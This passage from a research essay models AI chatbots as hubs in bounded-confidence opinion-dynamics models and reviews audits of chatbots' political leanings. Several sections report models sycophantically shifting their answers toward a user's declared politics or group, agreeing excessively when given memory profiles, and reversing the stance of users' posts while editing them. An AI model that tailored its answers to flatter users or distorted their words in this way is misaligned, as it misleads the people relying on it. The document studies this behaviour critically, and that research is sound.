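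Grok answered about 62% of these posts. Under Li and Porter's selection rule, a node picked as a partner always takes part, so a model of Grok should count its answers, not the requests it ignored. Even counting only answers, Grok averaged about 13,000 replies an hour, or 1,000 in less than five minutes. By comparison, more than three quarters of the people who called on it were fairly active users, with at least 1,000 posts each since joining X.

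In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) studied 169,137 exchanges with Grok from March to May 2025, just after its launch on X. They used another AI model to label the topics and found that 38% of exchanges concerned politics and 35.5% entertainment, though an exchange could have several topics. The labels are approximate, since the two human assistants who checked a sample agreed only moderately on topics. Still, politics is clearly a large part of what people ask Grok about.

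Migliarini and colleagues go further and describe Grok as an authoritative arbiter in polarizing debates. They sorted more than 180,000 threads into 1,112 topics, and the most common ones included Nigerian politics, the war in Ukraine and vaccine safety. The ten largest topics show which subjects stand out, but they can't establish what most people use Grok for. In Mei and colleagues' sample of English-language exchanges, users searched for general information in 51% of exchanges, checked facts in 21.7%, asked for support in an argument in about 19% and debated Grok itself in 13.5%. An exchange could fall into more than one category.

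Grok probably takes part in fewer political exchanges than ChatGPT, despite its high share of political replies. If 38% of its 2.2 million weekly replies are political, that is about 840,000 a week. ChatGPT would match that if only about one in 20,000 of its messages concerned politics. Public chatbots are easier to study, but most conversations between people and chatbots about contested questions may well be private.

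How often each person uses a chatbot is harder to establish. Bobek and colleagues report that 76.8% of Grok's users called on it only once, and describe adoption as widespread but shallow. But their data are a sample of Grok's replies, so a person who asked ten questions could easily appear in it only once. The true proportion of one-time users is therefore probably lower. The study also covers Grok's first months on X, when many people may have been trying it out.

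### Many replies, few readers

Most of Grok's public replies get few views, which limits how many people they can influence. When Mei and colleagues checked the replies again after 48 hours, half had 20 views or fewer and three quarters had no likes. Bobek and colleagues found a median of 44 views. The posts that opened the threads in Mei and colleagues' sample had a median of 39,304 views, so people often call on Grok under popular posts, but few readers of those posts see its reply.

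This is partly because people typically called on Grok 7.8 hours after a thread began, when most readers had presumably moved on. In Bobek and colleagues' data, Grok's median response time was under three minutes. The people who called on Grok also had fewer followers than those who started the threads.

It is fairer to compare Grok's replies with human replies than with opening posts. Migliarini and colleagues did this within the same threads and estimated that Grok's replies drew 8.3% fewer likes and 37.5% fewer answers. However, these threads were much more popular than usual. Grok's posts in them averaged about 39 likes, compared with fewer than one in Mei and colleagues' sample. The results suggest that people are less inclined to respond to Grok than to each other, but they provide little evidence of how many people see a typical reply.

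The DW model fits high activity with low reach fairly well, because meetings in pairs describe a private conversation better than a broadcast. A Grok reply with 20 views involves one exchange with the person who asked and at most about 19 other people who read the answer. Those readers might change their opinions, but they don't tell Grok what they think. A modeller could represent the reply as one ordinary meeting followed by several in which only the reader updates. Experiments on Grok's fact-checks address whether readers do change their minds.

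The approximation is worse for the few replies that become popular. The average reply had 147 views, seven times the median, so a small number of replies must account for most of the views. When many people read the same post at once, their opinions have no time to move out of range before they read it. Suppose a chatbot expresses an opinion of 0.50, the confidence bound is 0.3, and a person's opinion is 0.75. If the person reads the post immediately, the gap is 0.25, so the post can influence them. If they first meet a friend at 0.90 and the two compromise at 0.825, the gap grows to 0.325 and the post has no effect.

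Grok has far fewer interactions than private chatbots such as ChatGPT. If the average of 147 views per reply holds in all languages, Grok's replies receive about 320 million views a week. Even if every view counted as an interaction, that would be less than 2% of the messages people sent to ChatGPT each week in July 2025.

### Who starts the interaction?

In Li and Porter's model, the same weight determines how often a node starts an interaction and how often others pick it as a partner. This is a reasonable simplification for a person who posts often and has many friends, but chatbots mostly respond. A conversation with ChatGPT usually begins when a person types something, and Grok replies when someone tags it.

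The simplest correction is to give each node i a starting weight, a_i, and a separate weight for being picked, b_i:

P(i first) = a_i / (sum of all starting weights)

P(j second, given i) = b_j / (sum of the b weights of i's neighbours)

A chatbot then has a starting weight near zero and a very large b. If a and b are equal for every node, the rule reduces to Li and Porter's.

If the imaginary hub with half the total weight can only respond, it takes part in about 50% of all meetings instead of 75%, and its share of an ordinary node's meetings falls from 60% to about a third. A chatbot that can only respond would need a weight of about 105, instead of 50, to account for a tenth of people's meetings in a network of 500.

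Separate weights also change who meets the chatbot most. Suppose Dana often starts conversations but others rarely seek her out, with a = 3 and b = 1. Eli has the reverse, a = 1 and b = 3. In a large network without a chatbot, where the two kinds of weight have the same average, Dana and Eli take part in about the same number of meetings. But if a chatbot is added that never starts conversations, Dana will consult it three times as often as Eli, because people meet it only in conversations they start. Such a chatbot can't draw in people who seldom start conversations, however large its weight. This matters because, in Li and Porter's simulations, the quietest nodes are the most likely to lose contact with everyone else.

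Bobek and colleagues found that 79.8% of requests to Grok on X were replies in existing threads. Users often read a claim in someone else's post, doubt it or want support for it, and then call on Grok. The model doesn't capture this sequence because it draws each pair independently of the previous one. A more realistic version could make people more likely to turn to the chatbot just after meeting someone whose opinion is far from their own. Under bounded confidence, the chatbot would then enter when two people have just failed to influence each other.

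A starting weight of exactly zero would be too strict. Nobody had requested Grok's marketing video, which had several million times as many views as a typical reply. Bobek and colleagues excluded threads that Grok had started, so their data can't show how common such posts are. Newer products may also start more interactions. *OpenAI年度发布会实录* (赛博禅心, 2026), a report from OpenAI's September event, describes always-on personal agents called Dots that the company has released to some paying subscribers. Such an agent could contact its user first, though more likely about a task than about politics. At the same event, OpenAI brought ChatGPT into the workplace chat programs Slack and Teams, but there, as on X, a person has to tag it.

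## Is a chatbot one node or many?

Treating ChatGPT's conversations as the activity of a single node assumes that it gives every user much the same opinion. If it instead gives each user the answer they already favour, it behaves like hundreds of millions of separate nodes, each connected to one person.

Whether a chatbot is one node or many matters because only a shared partner can connect people. Suppose c = 0.3 and m = 0.25, and two people have opinions of 0.30 and 0.70, too far apart to influence each other. A chatbot that always expresses 0.50 to both is close enough to influence each of them. After each person has had two conversations with it, their opinions are about 0.39 and 0.61, close enough for them to influence each other directly. A chatbot that expresses 0.30 to the first person and 0.70 to the second changes neither opinion, however often they use it.

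The second chatbot is a set of nodes, each connected to only one person, so it can't carry influence between people. If it perfectly mirrored each person's opinions and accounted for a tenth of everyone's conversations, people would end up in the same groups as without it, but would take about 11% longer.

### A test with numbers

To tell the two cases apart, a researcher can put one question to a chatbot on behalf of many users, several times for each. The answers vary for two reasons. The average answer may differ from user to user, and repeated answers to the same user scatter by chance. The two parts add up:

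total variance = variance between the users' average answers + average variance among the answers to each user

Let S be the share of the variation in a chatbot's answers that depends on who is asking. If S is near 0, the answers only scatter around a common position, and the chatbot is one node. If S is near 1, the answers vary almost entirely by user, and the chatbot is closer to many nodes. Here are two invented chatbots, each with four users who ask the same question twice.

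| User's own opinion | Chatbot A's answers | Chatbot B's answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.48, 0.52 | 0.20, 0.24 |
| 0.40 | 0.46, 0.54 | 0.38, 0.42 |
| 0.60 | 0.47, 0.55 | 0.58, 0.62 |
| 0.80 | 0.45, 0.53 | 0.76, 0.80 |

For chatbot A, the variance between users is 0.00005 out of a total of 0.00135, so S is about 4%. For chatbot B, the variance between users is 0.0442 out of 0.0446, so S is about 99%. Both chatbots have an average answer of 0.50, so they would look the same in a study that reported only average positions.

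S can be high even when a chatbot's answers to different users barely differ. A chatbot that always gave one user 0.50 and another 0.51 would have an S of 100%. The slope, k, is therefore also useful. It is how much the chatbot's answer rises when the user's opinion rises by 1, and it is about 0 for chatbot A and 0.94 for chatbot B.

With a common position M and a slope k, a user at x hears M + k(x − M), so the gap between user and chatbot is (1 − k) times the user's distance from M. Partial accommodation therefore brings more users within the chatbot's range but weakens its pull on those already in range. For example, let M = 0.5, c = 0.3 and m = 0.25, and take a user at 0.90. A chatbot with k = 0 is 0.40 away and has no influence. With k = 0.5, it expresses 0.70, which is within range, and the user moves to 0.85. The pull is toward M when k is below 1 and vanishes at k = 1. Above 1, the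 chatbot overstates the user's view and pushes people apart.

### Evidence for a common position

Researchers usually measure a chatbot's politics with questionnaires written for people. In *The political preferences of LLMs*, Rozado (2024) gave 11 political tests to 24 large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, and most models scored left of centre on most tests. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning bias in popular models.

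A more recent study also found that different companies' models are politically similar. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, tested six models from five developers in April 2026. On the Political Compass Test, converted to a scale from 0 (left) to 1 (right), GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1 all scored between 0.19 and 0.23. The exception was Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, at 0.40. Each model's answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' on 57 to 63% of 1,540 questions from US surveys, and on 75 to 82% of the 293 questions that divided the parties most.

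If four companies' models have nearly the same position, someone who switches between them meets roughly the same opinion. A modeller could then merge them into a single hub with their combined activity. Similar scores on one test are only rough evidence for this, since two models can have the same total score but answer many questions differently. The developers have also released newer models since that test.

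The pattern also appears outside the United States. In *LLMs are ideological chameleons*, Soares, de Almeida and colleagues (2026) had 21 models rate opposing pairs of statements about Brazilian politics. When given no information about the user, every model except Grok 4.1 Fast favoured the left-leaning statements overall. Soares and colleagues warn that the midpoint of their scale may not be politically neutral, because AI models wrote the statements and may have phrased one side's more persuasively.

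Even the supposedly neutral scores may partly reflect accommodation to an imagined user rather than a chatbot's own opinion. Törnberg and Schimmel asked the models which answer the person asking wanted to hear. With no information about that person, the models picked the answer typical of Democrats 75% of the time, and they usually described the person as a researcher or pollster. This matters less for opinion networks, because people who reveal nothing about their politics probably still get a common position, whatever its origin. When the question came from an "ordinary American", a student or a retiree, the answers shifted by less than a tenth as much as they did for a conservative Republican.

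The *Financial Times* analysis of March 2026 used conversations instead of questionnaires. According to Hvylya's *Grok nudges right, GPT nudges left*, the journalist John Burn-Murdoch had the main chatbots discuss 61 topics from a large US election survey with simulated users. Half of the users had no political background, and half had personas based on real Americans' beliefs. GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek moved users toward the centre-left, and Grok moved them toward the centre-right. On average, all of them moved hardliners on both sides away from extreme positions, even when the chatbot knew the user's politics.

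No real person changed their mind in this analysis. James Rosen-Birch, writing in UnHerd (2026), points out that the user's final position came from a formula:

final position = 0.8 × user's starting position + 0.2 × chatbot's reply

This is one-sided updating with m = 0.2 and no confidence bound. The size of the pull is an assumption, and Rosen-Birch argues that the persuasion study cited to support it doesn't justify it, because that study tested chatbots instructed to persuade. The formula also makes some moderation unavoidable, since a user who starts at one end of the scale moves inward unless the reply is at the same end.

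The analysis can show where the replies lay on the opinion scale. A user at 0.90 moves to 0.86 if the reply is at 0.70, but stays at 0.90 if the reply is also at 0.90. Hardliners moderated on average, so the replies to them must have been less extreme than their own views. This is evidence that k is below 1, which is a much weaker claim than that everyone hears the same thing.

### Evidence that answers follow the user

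Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter its user. Törnberg and Schimmel tested for it by adding one sentence from the user asking for the model's view "as a conservative Republican". On the 500 survey questions that divided the parties most, the share of answers closer to Democrats fell from 70–77% to 14–43%. GPT-5's score on the Political Compass Test moved from 0.23 to 0.62, a shift more than ten times the full spread among the five similar models.

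When the user was instead a progressive Democrat, the models moved much less, and the share of answers closer to Democrats rose to between 85 and 93%. This would be expected if their default answers already suited such a user. A single slope therefore describes these models badly, because k is much larger to the right of their default position than to the left.

In Brazil, Soares and colleagues found that all 21 models shifted toward the user's declared side, often by more than the models differed from one another. The shifts were large on the economy and security but small on corruption and democratic institutions. The same chatbot could therefore be close to one node on questions where it shifts little, and many nodes where it shifts a lot.

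A small shift doesn't always indicate a firm opinion. Llama 3.1 8B was among the steadiest models in that study, but it agreed with more than 90% of all statements, whoever was asking. Since the statements came in opposing pairs, it must often have agreed with both sides. Those answers cancelled out, which kept its calculated position near the middle, but a real user would probably have heard agreement whichever side they argued for.

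A chatbot can respond to the group a person belongs to or to what the person argues. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) tested the two effects separately in 13 models, using 450 US policy questions. Prompts included the user's political group, a first-person argument, both, or neither. Other AI models scored the replies from −10 (left) to +10 (right).

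The group description alone moved all 13 models, and the argument alone moved most of them. The models that responded most to one tended to respond least to the other, with a rank correlation of −0.76. For Kimi K2.5, the difference between the rightward and leftward shifts was 15.8 points with group descriptions and −5.2 with arguments, meaning the model moved against the user's argument. For Llama 3.3 70B, the difference was 4.6 points with group descriptions and 10.3 with arguments. When a user had both a group and an argument, the shift was much smaller than the sum of the two separate shifts.

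A chatbot that responds to people's labels rather than their arguments falls between one node and many, because it has a position for each group instead of each person. When a "committed conservative" argued for a left-leaning policy, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B still shifted almost 7 points to the right. Such a chatbot would act as one hub for conservatives and another for progressives. It could draw a conservative with unusual views back toward the group's typical view, which a chatbot that only reflected each person's own views would not do.

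### The "AI Pandering" audit

In these experiments, the chatbot was told the user's politics or opinion outright and gave a single answer. Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2026), in *AI Pandering*, tested long conversations in which the chatbot had to infer the user's views. They had another AI model, DeepSeek-V3.2, play five political personas, from an extreme conservative to an extreme liberal. The personas discussed immigration, elections and vaccines with ChatGPT-4o and Grok, arguing for their views without naming their ideology. Each persona spoke in three tones (confrontational, curious or sympathetic), with 100 runs for each combination of persona and tone.

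The simulated user tried to persuade the chatbot, then ended the conversation with one of two codewords, depending on whether it judged that it had succeeded or that the case was hopeless. *AI Pandering* reports that the chatbots converged toward the user's initial view in 60 to 90% of conversations. According to a separate AI check, the simulated users rarely gave up their positions, so the chatbots did most of the shifting.

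The measure favors the hypothesis, because the simulated user did both the persuading and the judging. Parts of the personas' views were also easy to accept. The extreme conservative held that people have a right to question official medical claims, and the mainstream liberal held that medical professionals should determine vaccine safety. A chatbot could agree with both without contradicting itself, so a high rate of agreement doesn't show that it took opposite positions on the same question.

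The follow-up questions are a stricter test, because every persona asked them in the same words. When asked whether many illegal immigrants voted in the 2020 US election, ChatGPT answered with a clear "no" in roughly 60 to 70% of conversations with extreme conservatives, and in more than 85% of those with centrists and liberals. It was close to one node on vaccines and global warming. It rejected the idea that vaccines do more harm than good in practically every conversation, and its explanation of global warming didn't depend on the persona.

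Book recommendations varied far more. Grok suggested conservative authors to extreme conservatives over 90% of the time and to extreme liberals less than 4% of the time. ChatGPT rarely suggested conservative authors to anyone, but when it did, the user was usually conservative.

Bisbee and colleagues regard their results as an upper bound, since the personas expressed their politics more clearly and consistently than most people do. They also examined 7,674 political conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real exchanges with older versions of ChatGPT. They scored the user's and the chatbot's vocabulary from −1 (terms such as "undocumented worker") to +1 (terms such as "illegal immigrant"). When the user's score rose by 1, the chatbot's rose by 0.32, and the user's wording accounted for about 15% of the variation in the chatbot's. The first figure resembles k and the second a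 rough lower estimate of S, but both measure vocabulary, and a chatbot can repeat the phrase "voter fraud" while explaining that there was very little of it.

### What memory adds

Few users announce their politics. In several hundred thousand WildChat conversations, Bisbee and colleagues found only 39 users who explicitly called themselves liberal and 3 who called themselves conservative. If chatbots adapted only to explicit labels, most users would get the same position.

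Memory could change this by carrying information from one conversation to the next. ChatGPT can save details about a user, draw on past chats, and apply the user's custom instructions to every conversation, according to *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025). Someone who once mentioned a political party meeting could receive a tailored answer to a question about taxes months later.

Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested whether memory of a user makes chatbots more agreeable, using two weeks of real chats from 38 US students. They gave several models a memory profile based on each student's chats and asked for personal advice. Excessive agreement rose by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini, but GPT-5.1 showed no significant change. This suggests that developers can offer memory without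 making a chatbot more agreeable.

Two weeks of conversation changed the chatbots' political explanations less. Claude Sonnet 4 inferred the student's views at least somewhat accurately for 45% of participants, and GPT-4.1 Mini did so for 71%. The explanations moved closer to the students' views only where the inference was right, and then by about 0.25 to 0.5 points on a four-point scale.

Not all of the extra agreement is tailored to the user, either. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models a profile of the user just before a question where agreeing was often inappropriate. The rate of inappropriate agreement rose by about 7 percentage points. It also rose when the models saw a conversation with a different person, from which they couldn't have learned this user's views. The questions covered much more than politics, so the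 figure is only a general guide to how strongly a profile affects agreement.

### Why the studies seem to disagree

The designs differ in what the chatbot knew and in what the researchers counted.

| Study | Models | Source of the user's politics | Format | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Törnberg and Schimmel | 6 | One sentence from the user | Multiple-choice questions | Large shift for conservatives, small for progressives |
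| Soares and colleagues | 21 | A background note | Ratings of single statements | Every model shifts toward the user |
| Fu and colleagues | 13 | A group description, an argument or both | One short written reply | Groups move all models, arguments most |
| Bisbee and colleagues | ChatGPT-4o and Grok | Inferred from the conversation | Long conversations | Convergence in 60–90% of conversations |
| Jain and colleagues | 2 for politics | Inferred from real chats | Written explanations | Shift only when the inference is right |
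| *Financial Times*, as reported by Hvylya | Grok, GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek | A persona for half of the users | Simulated discussions | Replies draw hardliners inward |

The slope explains most of the apparent conflict between the last result and the others. Suppose a chatbot's default position is 0.40 and it expresses 0.70 to a user at 0.90. An audit of sycophancy would record a large shift of 0.30 toward the user, while an analysis of moderation would record a reply 0.20 less extreme than the user's view. Both would be correct, and k would be 0.6.

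The explicit labels probably exaggerate the slope in ordinary use because, as Törnberg and Schimmel acknowledge, saying that the user is conservative can work partly as an instruction to answer like a conservative. But single questions leave out any adaptation that builds up over a conversation. In the "AI Pandering" audit, the similarity between the two sides' messages grew only slightly from turn to turn, which suggests that most of the adaptation happens early.

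None of the studies calculates S for a representative sample of users. The evidence best supports treating a chatbot as close to one node for people who reveal little about themselves and on questions with a firm factual answer, and as closer to many nodes when it knows the user's politics and the question is about values. Since k appears to be well above 0 but usually below 1, a model of opinion dynamics should include both a common position and an adjustment for each user.

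### Several hubs, each with its own public

Even if each chatbot gave all its users the same answers, chatbots could still differ from one another in their positions. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* lists the choices that can shape a model's views, from the selection of training data to later adjustments to its behaviour. Making a chatbot with a chosen slant is also cheap. Rozado moved models to particular places on the political spectrum with modest amounts of additional training text.

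Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* tested seven chatbots and found that only Grok had changed noticeably as politics in Washington shifted. The paper also describes how newer chatbots on conservative social media sites are dividing the field along political lines.

Separate hubs matter most if people choose the one they already agree with. Research discussed in Free Systems' *Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You* suggests that users prefer chatbots that share their political views, even though those chatbots leave them less informed. The *Financial Times* analysis built this sorting in by matching simulated users with chatbots based on survey data about partisans' preferred platforms.

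Under bounded confidence, this arrangement can make people more moderate and still divide them. Suppose opinions start evenly spread from 0 to 1, the confidence bound c is 0.3, and two chatbots hold fixed positions at 0.30 and 0.70. Everyone talks often to the nearer chatbot and seldom to anyone else. The lower half of the population gathers near 0.30 and the upper half near 0.70. Polarization, measured by the scaled standard deviation, falls from 0.58 to about 0.40, but the population has fragmented because the two groups are 0.40 apart, which is more than c.

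If the chatbots were at 0.40 and 0.60 instead, the groups would be only 0.20 apart and members of each could still influence the other. The outcome depends on whether the distance between the hubs is smaller than the confidence bound. Neither the political tests nor the *Financial Times* analysis measured that bound, so it isn't yet known whether the distance between Grok and its competitors is smaller. People who regularly use both kinds of chatbot would also help keep the groups connected, because the two hubs would pull them toward opinions in between.

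## What happens when the busiest node holds a fixed position?

The chatbots at 0.30 and 0.70 in the last example never changed their opinions, however many people they talked with. This departs from the DW rule, under which a busy node changes its own opinion as often as it changes others'. A fixed opinion is probably closer to how chatbots work, since what one person says to a chatbot doesn't normally change what it tells the next.

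### One-sided updating

Let h be the hub's position and x a user's opinion. A conversation changes only x, and only if the distance |x − h| is less than c:

x becomes x + m(h − x)

The user's remaining distance from the hub is h − x − m(h − x), which equals (1 − m)(h − x). Each conversation therefore multiplies the distance by 1 − m. After k conversations, with no other meetings in between,

distance from the hub = (1 − m)^k × starting distance

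With m = 0.1, seven conversations move a user just over halfway to the hub, and 22 move them nine tenths of the way. Users at a distance of c or more don't move, however often they talk to it.

The population's average is no longer constant, because the hub doesn't move to offset the user's change. Each conversation within the bound shifts the average of N users by m(h − x)/N. If every user starts within the bound and keeps talking to the hub, they all end up at h, whatever their initial average. Under the DW rule, the hub's opinion would count no more than anyone else's.

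With a narrower bound, a hub can attract many people without changing the average. Suppose opinions start evenly spread from 0 to 1, c is 0.3, and people talk only to the hub. A hub at 0.9 gathers the 40% of people above 0.6 and raises the overall average from 0.50 to 0.54. A hub at 0.7 gathers 60% of people, but the average stays at 0.50 because the hub pulls as many people down as up. A stable average in a poll would therefore not rule out a strong influence.

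### Why a faster hub can persuade fewer people

People outside the hub's range can still come to share its position if others bring them closer. Suppose the hub is at 0.5, c = 0.3 and m = 0.1, and Fay starts at 0.10 and Gus at 0.35. Fay is 0.40 from the hub, so the hub can't influence her directly. Gus is within range of both Fay and the hub.

If Gus talks to the hub four times before he meets Fay, his opinion moves to 0.365, 0.379, 0.391 and then 0.402. The gap between him and Fay grows from 0.25 to 0.302, so they can no longer influence each other. Gus ends up at 0.5, while Fay stays at 0.10.

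Now suppose Gus alternates between Fay and the hub, starting with Fay. Each meeting with Fay moves him down a little and her up. After six meetings with Fay and five conversations with the hub, Gus is at about 0.326 and Fay is at 0.213. She is now within the hub's range, and both will end up at 0.5 if they keep talking to it. In the other case, four conversations with the hub were enough to separate Gus from Fay. Here he has five, but the meetings in between keep the two in contact.

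The risk of separation depends on the hub's share of Gus's interactions. If that share is p and all his other meetings are with Fay, the chance that he talks to the hub four times before he meets her is p⁴. At p = 0.1, roughly ChatGPT's estimated share of its users' conversations, the chance is 1 in 10,000. At p = 0.6, the share for the imaginary hub with half the network's weight, it is 13%, and at p = 0.9 it is 66%. Gus and Fay can also lose contact later, but once they have met at their starting positions, separating them takes nine consecutive conversations with the hub.

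A more persuasive hub needs fewer conversations to separate Fay and Gus. If each conversation closed half the gap to the hub, one would move Gus to 0.425, out of Fay's range. The chance of separation before their first meeting would then be p, or 1 in 10 for a hub with ChatGPT's share. How far a chatbot moves people in one conversation may therefore matter as much as how often they use it.

### Messages that come too often

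The same trade-off appears in larger populations. *How to make an efficient propaganda* (Carletti, Fanelli and colleagues, 2006) adds a constant message to a DW population of 200 people. When two people within range of each other meet, each moves halfway toward the other's opinion (m = 0.5). After every T meetings, the message reaches everyone at once, and those within range move halfway toward it.

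The table shows three of their runs with c = 0.4 and a message at 0.1. The middle column gives the average number of meetings a person has between messages, calculated from the population size.

| Meetings between messages (T) | Meetings per person | End state |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2 | One group at the message's position, an opposing group near 0.7 |
| 1,150 | 11.5 | Everyone at the message's position |
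| 2,700 | 27 | One group at the message's position, another close to 0.5 |

When the message is very frequent, people near its position quickly converge on it. Those at the far end of the scale stay out of its range and draw some moderates toward them. When the message is rare, most people compromise near 0.5 before it can attract them, and they are then too far from it to be influenced. At the intermediate frequency, moderates have time to pull people in from the far end but not to settle in the middle.

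How often the message is sent matters only for some values of the confidence bound c. If c is wide enough for the message to reach the whole scale, it always wins everyone over, but for a message at 0.1, c must exceed 0.9. If c is below about 0.28, the population would divide even without the message, and the message attracts only people who started near it, however often it is sent. Between these limits, sending the message too often can prevent it from winning everyone over. Sending it too rarely can also do this, but only if the message is more than c from the centre.

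Sîrbu, Loreto and colleagues (2016), in *Opinion dynamics: models, extensions and external effects*, report a similar result from other work on the DW model. An extreme message succeeds in a closed-minded population only if people hear it often enough and also interact with one another.

These frequencies don't carry over directly to chatbots. A broadcast moves everyone in range at once, whereas a chatbot's users talk to it at different times and may meet one another in between. Each message also has a very strong effect, closing half the gap. A weaker message could probably be sent more often without creating an opposition.

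### Messages that are too strong

Making the hub more persuasive can backfire even if it contacts people no more often. *The saturation threshold of public opinion* (Gargiulo, Lottini and Mazzoni, 2008) models 1,000 people connected to a "Big-Agent", a hub that contacts everyone at a fixed rate and always holds the opinion +1 on a scale from −1 to +1. People with more extreme opinions have narrower confidence bounds.

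Even a weak hub drew the central group to its position. But as the hub's strength increased toward the maximum, the group around it shrank and an opposing group grew near the other end of the scale. This happened even in a setting where everyone would have agreed without the hub.

Hegselmann, in *Bounded Confidence, Radical Groups, and Charismatic Leaders* (2014), found a similar reversal in the HK model, where everyone averages all the opinions within range at once. He added a group of radicals who all hold the same opinion and never change it. Five such radicals have the same effect as one charismatic leader whose opinion counts five times, so the model also describes a single hub whose strength can be varied. If a person has ten opinions within range besides the leader's, including their own, a leader who counts five times supplies a third of the new average, and one who counts fifty times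 supplies five sixths.

Hegselmann placed the radicals at 0.9 among 50 ordinary people with evenly spaced opinions, then varied the number of radicals from 1 to 50 and the ordinary people's bound from 0.01 to 0.5. For some bounds, adding radicals steadily reduced the number of people who ended up at 0.9. For others, a few radicals converted nobody, a larger number converted everyone, and a still larger number converted fewer people. With a bound of 0.2 and five radicals, the chain of people connecting the radicals to the rest broke by the fourth round.

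In another version, contact with radicals also makes people less open to other views. This generally reduced the number of converts, because people who have moved toward the radicals stop listening to those further away and can't be drawn back, and others become too closed to follow. Hegselmann cautions that he ran each combination only once, always with the same regular starting opinions, which could hide the effects of random variation. He and Krause extended the model to other constant signals in 2015.

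### Bots with too many contacts

Unlike a small group of radicals, a chatbot has a tie to every one of its users. In *The strength of weak bots*, Keijzer and Mäs (2021) varied how many people a bot contacts and how often it sends messages. They studied automated social media accounts that spread false claims, using a model by the political scientist Robert Axelrod instead of a bounded-confidence model.

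The model has 144 people arranged in a ring, each tied to the 12 nearest. Everyone holds three beliefs, each with three possible versions. When one person sends another a belief they differ on, the chance that the recipient adopts it equals the share of beliefs they already have in common. Two people who agree on nothing therefore can't influence each other, much like people whose opinions are at least c apart.

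The bot never changes its beliefs, and one of them is new to the population. The bot's success is the share of people who hold the new belief at the end. About 44% of people start with nothing in common with the bot, so they can adopt the new belief only after other people's influence has made them more like the bot.

Keijzer and Mäs tested 100 combinations of bot activity and connectedness, running each 25 times. On average, busier bots and better-connected bots both spread the new belief to fewer people. When a bot that sent 15% of all messages had ties to 95% of the population instead of 5%, the converts among its direct contacts rose from 5% to 73% of the population. But converts among everyone else fell from 79% to 4% of the population, so the total fell from 84% to 77%.

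In the setting closest to a popular chatbot, the bot has ties to 95% of people, and making it busier reduced its success among its own contacts from 84% to 55%. This surprised Keijzer and Mäs, who had expected high activity to reduce mainly a bot's indirect influence. They suggest that people who adopt the bot's belief may later drop it and then need to get it again from friends who hold it. If the bot's early converts have become too different from their friends, those friends never adopt the belief and can't pass it back.

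The result held when people sent messages to all their contacts at once, when the network was a grid instead of a ring, and when some people had many more ties than others. The exception was a bot tied only to the least-connected twelfth of the population, which did better when it was busier. Keijzer and Mäs say the effect is still largely untested outside simulations.

Even an accurate chatbot could divide a population if its users changed their minds much faster than the people around them. Hegselmann and Krause raised the same concern about true beliefs, because people who move quickly toward the truth can leave others behind.

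### Networks of like-minded friends

Whether the people left behind form their own group may depend on who is friends with whom. In *The role of homophily in the emergence of opinion controversies* (Gargiulo and Gandica, 2016), new members of a network prefer friends who are similar to them and already popular. This produces like-minded communities with some ties between them.

Without media, such networks reached consensus more easily than networks in which similarity played no role. Adding a one-sided media source reversed this advantage. The source attracted fewer people, and its opponents formed a cohesive group even under weaker media pressure than was needed to create opposition in other networks. Gargiulo and Gandica explain that in earlier simulations without such communities, strong media pressure left many scattered opponents but no second large group.

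Fragmentation requires a large opposing group, not just scattered opponents. Carletti and colleagues found such a group in a population where anyone could meet anyone, so it can form even when the network isn't divided into communities. Competition between sources can also contribute to fragmentation. Sîrbu, Loreto and colleagues report that competing media appeared to favour it in one extension of the DW model.

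### AI that edits what people say to each other

AI can also influence people who never consult it, by changing the messages they receive from others. For more than two years, LinkedIn offered an AI feature that rewrote users' posts, and X has a button that asks Grok to explain a post. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) measured whether such tools change the opinions people express, then modelled the effect on a whole network.

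The researchers asked nine language models from five families, including GPT, Llama and Gemma, to improve Twitter posts or turn arguments from the internet into posts, while keeping the writer's voice and meaning. The texts covered 13 contested topics, such as gun control, feminism and nuclear energy. Text classifiers rated each original and new version from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). They correctly identified the stance of about 87% of the human-written Twitter posts and 90% of the arguments.

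All nine models shifted opinions, largely in the same directions across model families. When Google's Gemma 3 12B improved the Twitter posts, it moved them in favour of every topic except atheism. The topics included both Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, which suggests the shift partly reflects a tendency towards positive language and not only a political leaning.

The main analysis left out posts that changed sides, on the grounds that users would be unlikely to publish them. These reversals were common and lopsided. Gemma 3 12B turned 61% of posts against feminism into posts in favour, but only 0.4% of posts in favour into posts against. For GPT-5.6 Luna, the figures were 19% and 0.9%. On the death penalty, Gemma turned 22% of posts in favour into posts against, but only 0.3% of posts against into posts in favour.

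Some of the reversals look like failures to recognise sarcasm. One post mocked concern about melting ice and carried a hashtag calling climate change a hoax, and a Ministral model rewrote it as a sincere call for climate action. A writer would probably notice such a complete reversal, but might accept a smaller shift in the same direction.

A model's stated opinion only roughly predicts how it edits, with a correlation of 0.41 across models and topics. When asked directly about atheism, the models expressed favourable opinions, but they edited other people's posts against it. Political questionnaires could therefore misidentify the position of a chatbot that mostly edits text.

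### How a small nudge accumulates

Tsirtsis and colleagues used a version of the Friedkin-Johnsen model, where g is the weight a person gives to their first opinion, or their stubbornness. The rest of the weight goes to friends' posts, but now the AI edits each post before anyone reads it. If the writer's opinion is x, readers see

s × x + (1 − s) × n

Here n is the AI's neutral point, the one opinion that it leaves unchanged, and s measures how much of the writer's own opinion survives the edit. At s = 1, the AI changes nothing. Substituting the edited posts into the model gives

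new opinion = g × first opinion + (1 − g)s × friends' average + (1 − g)(1 − s) × n

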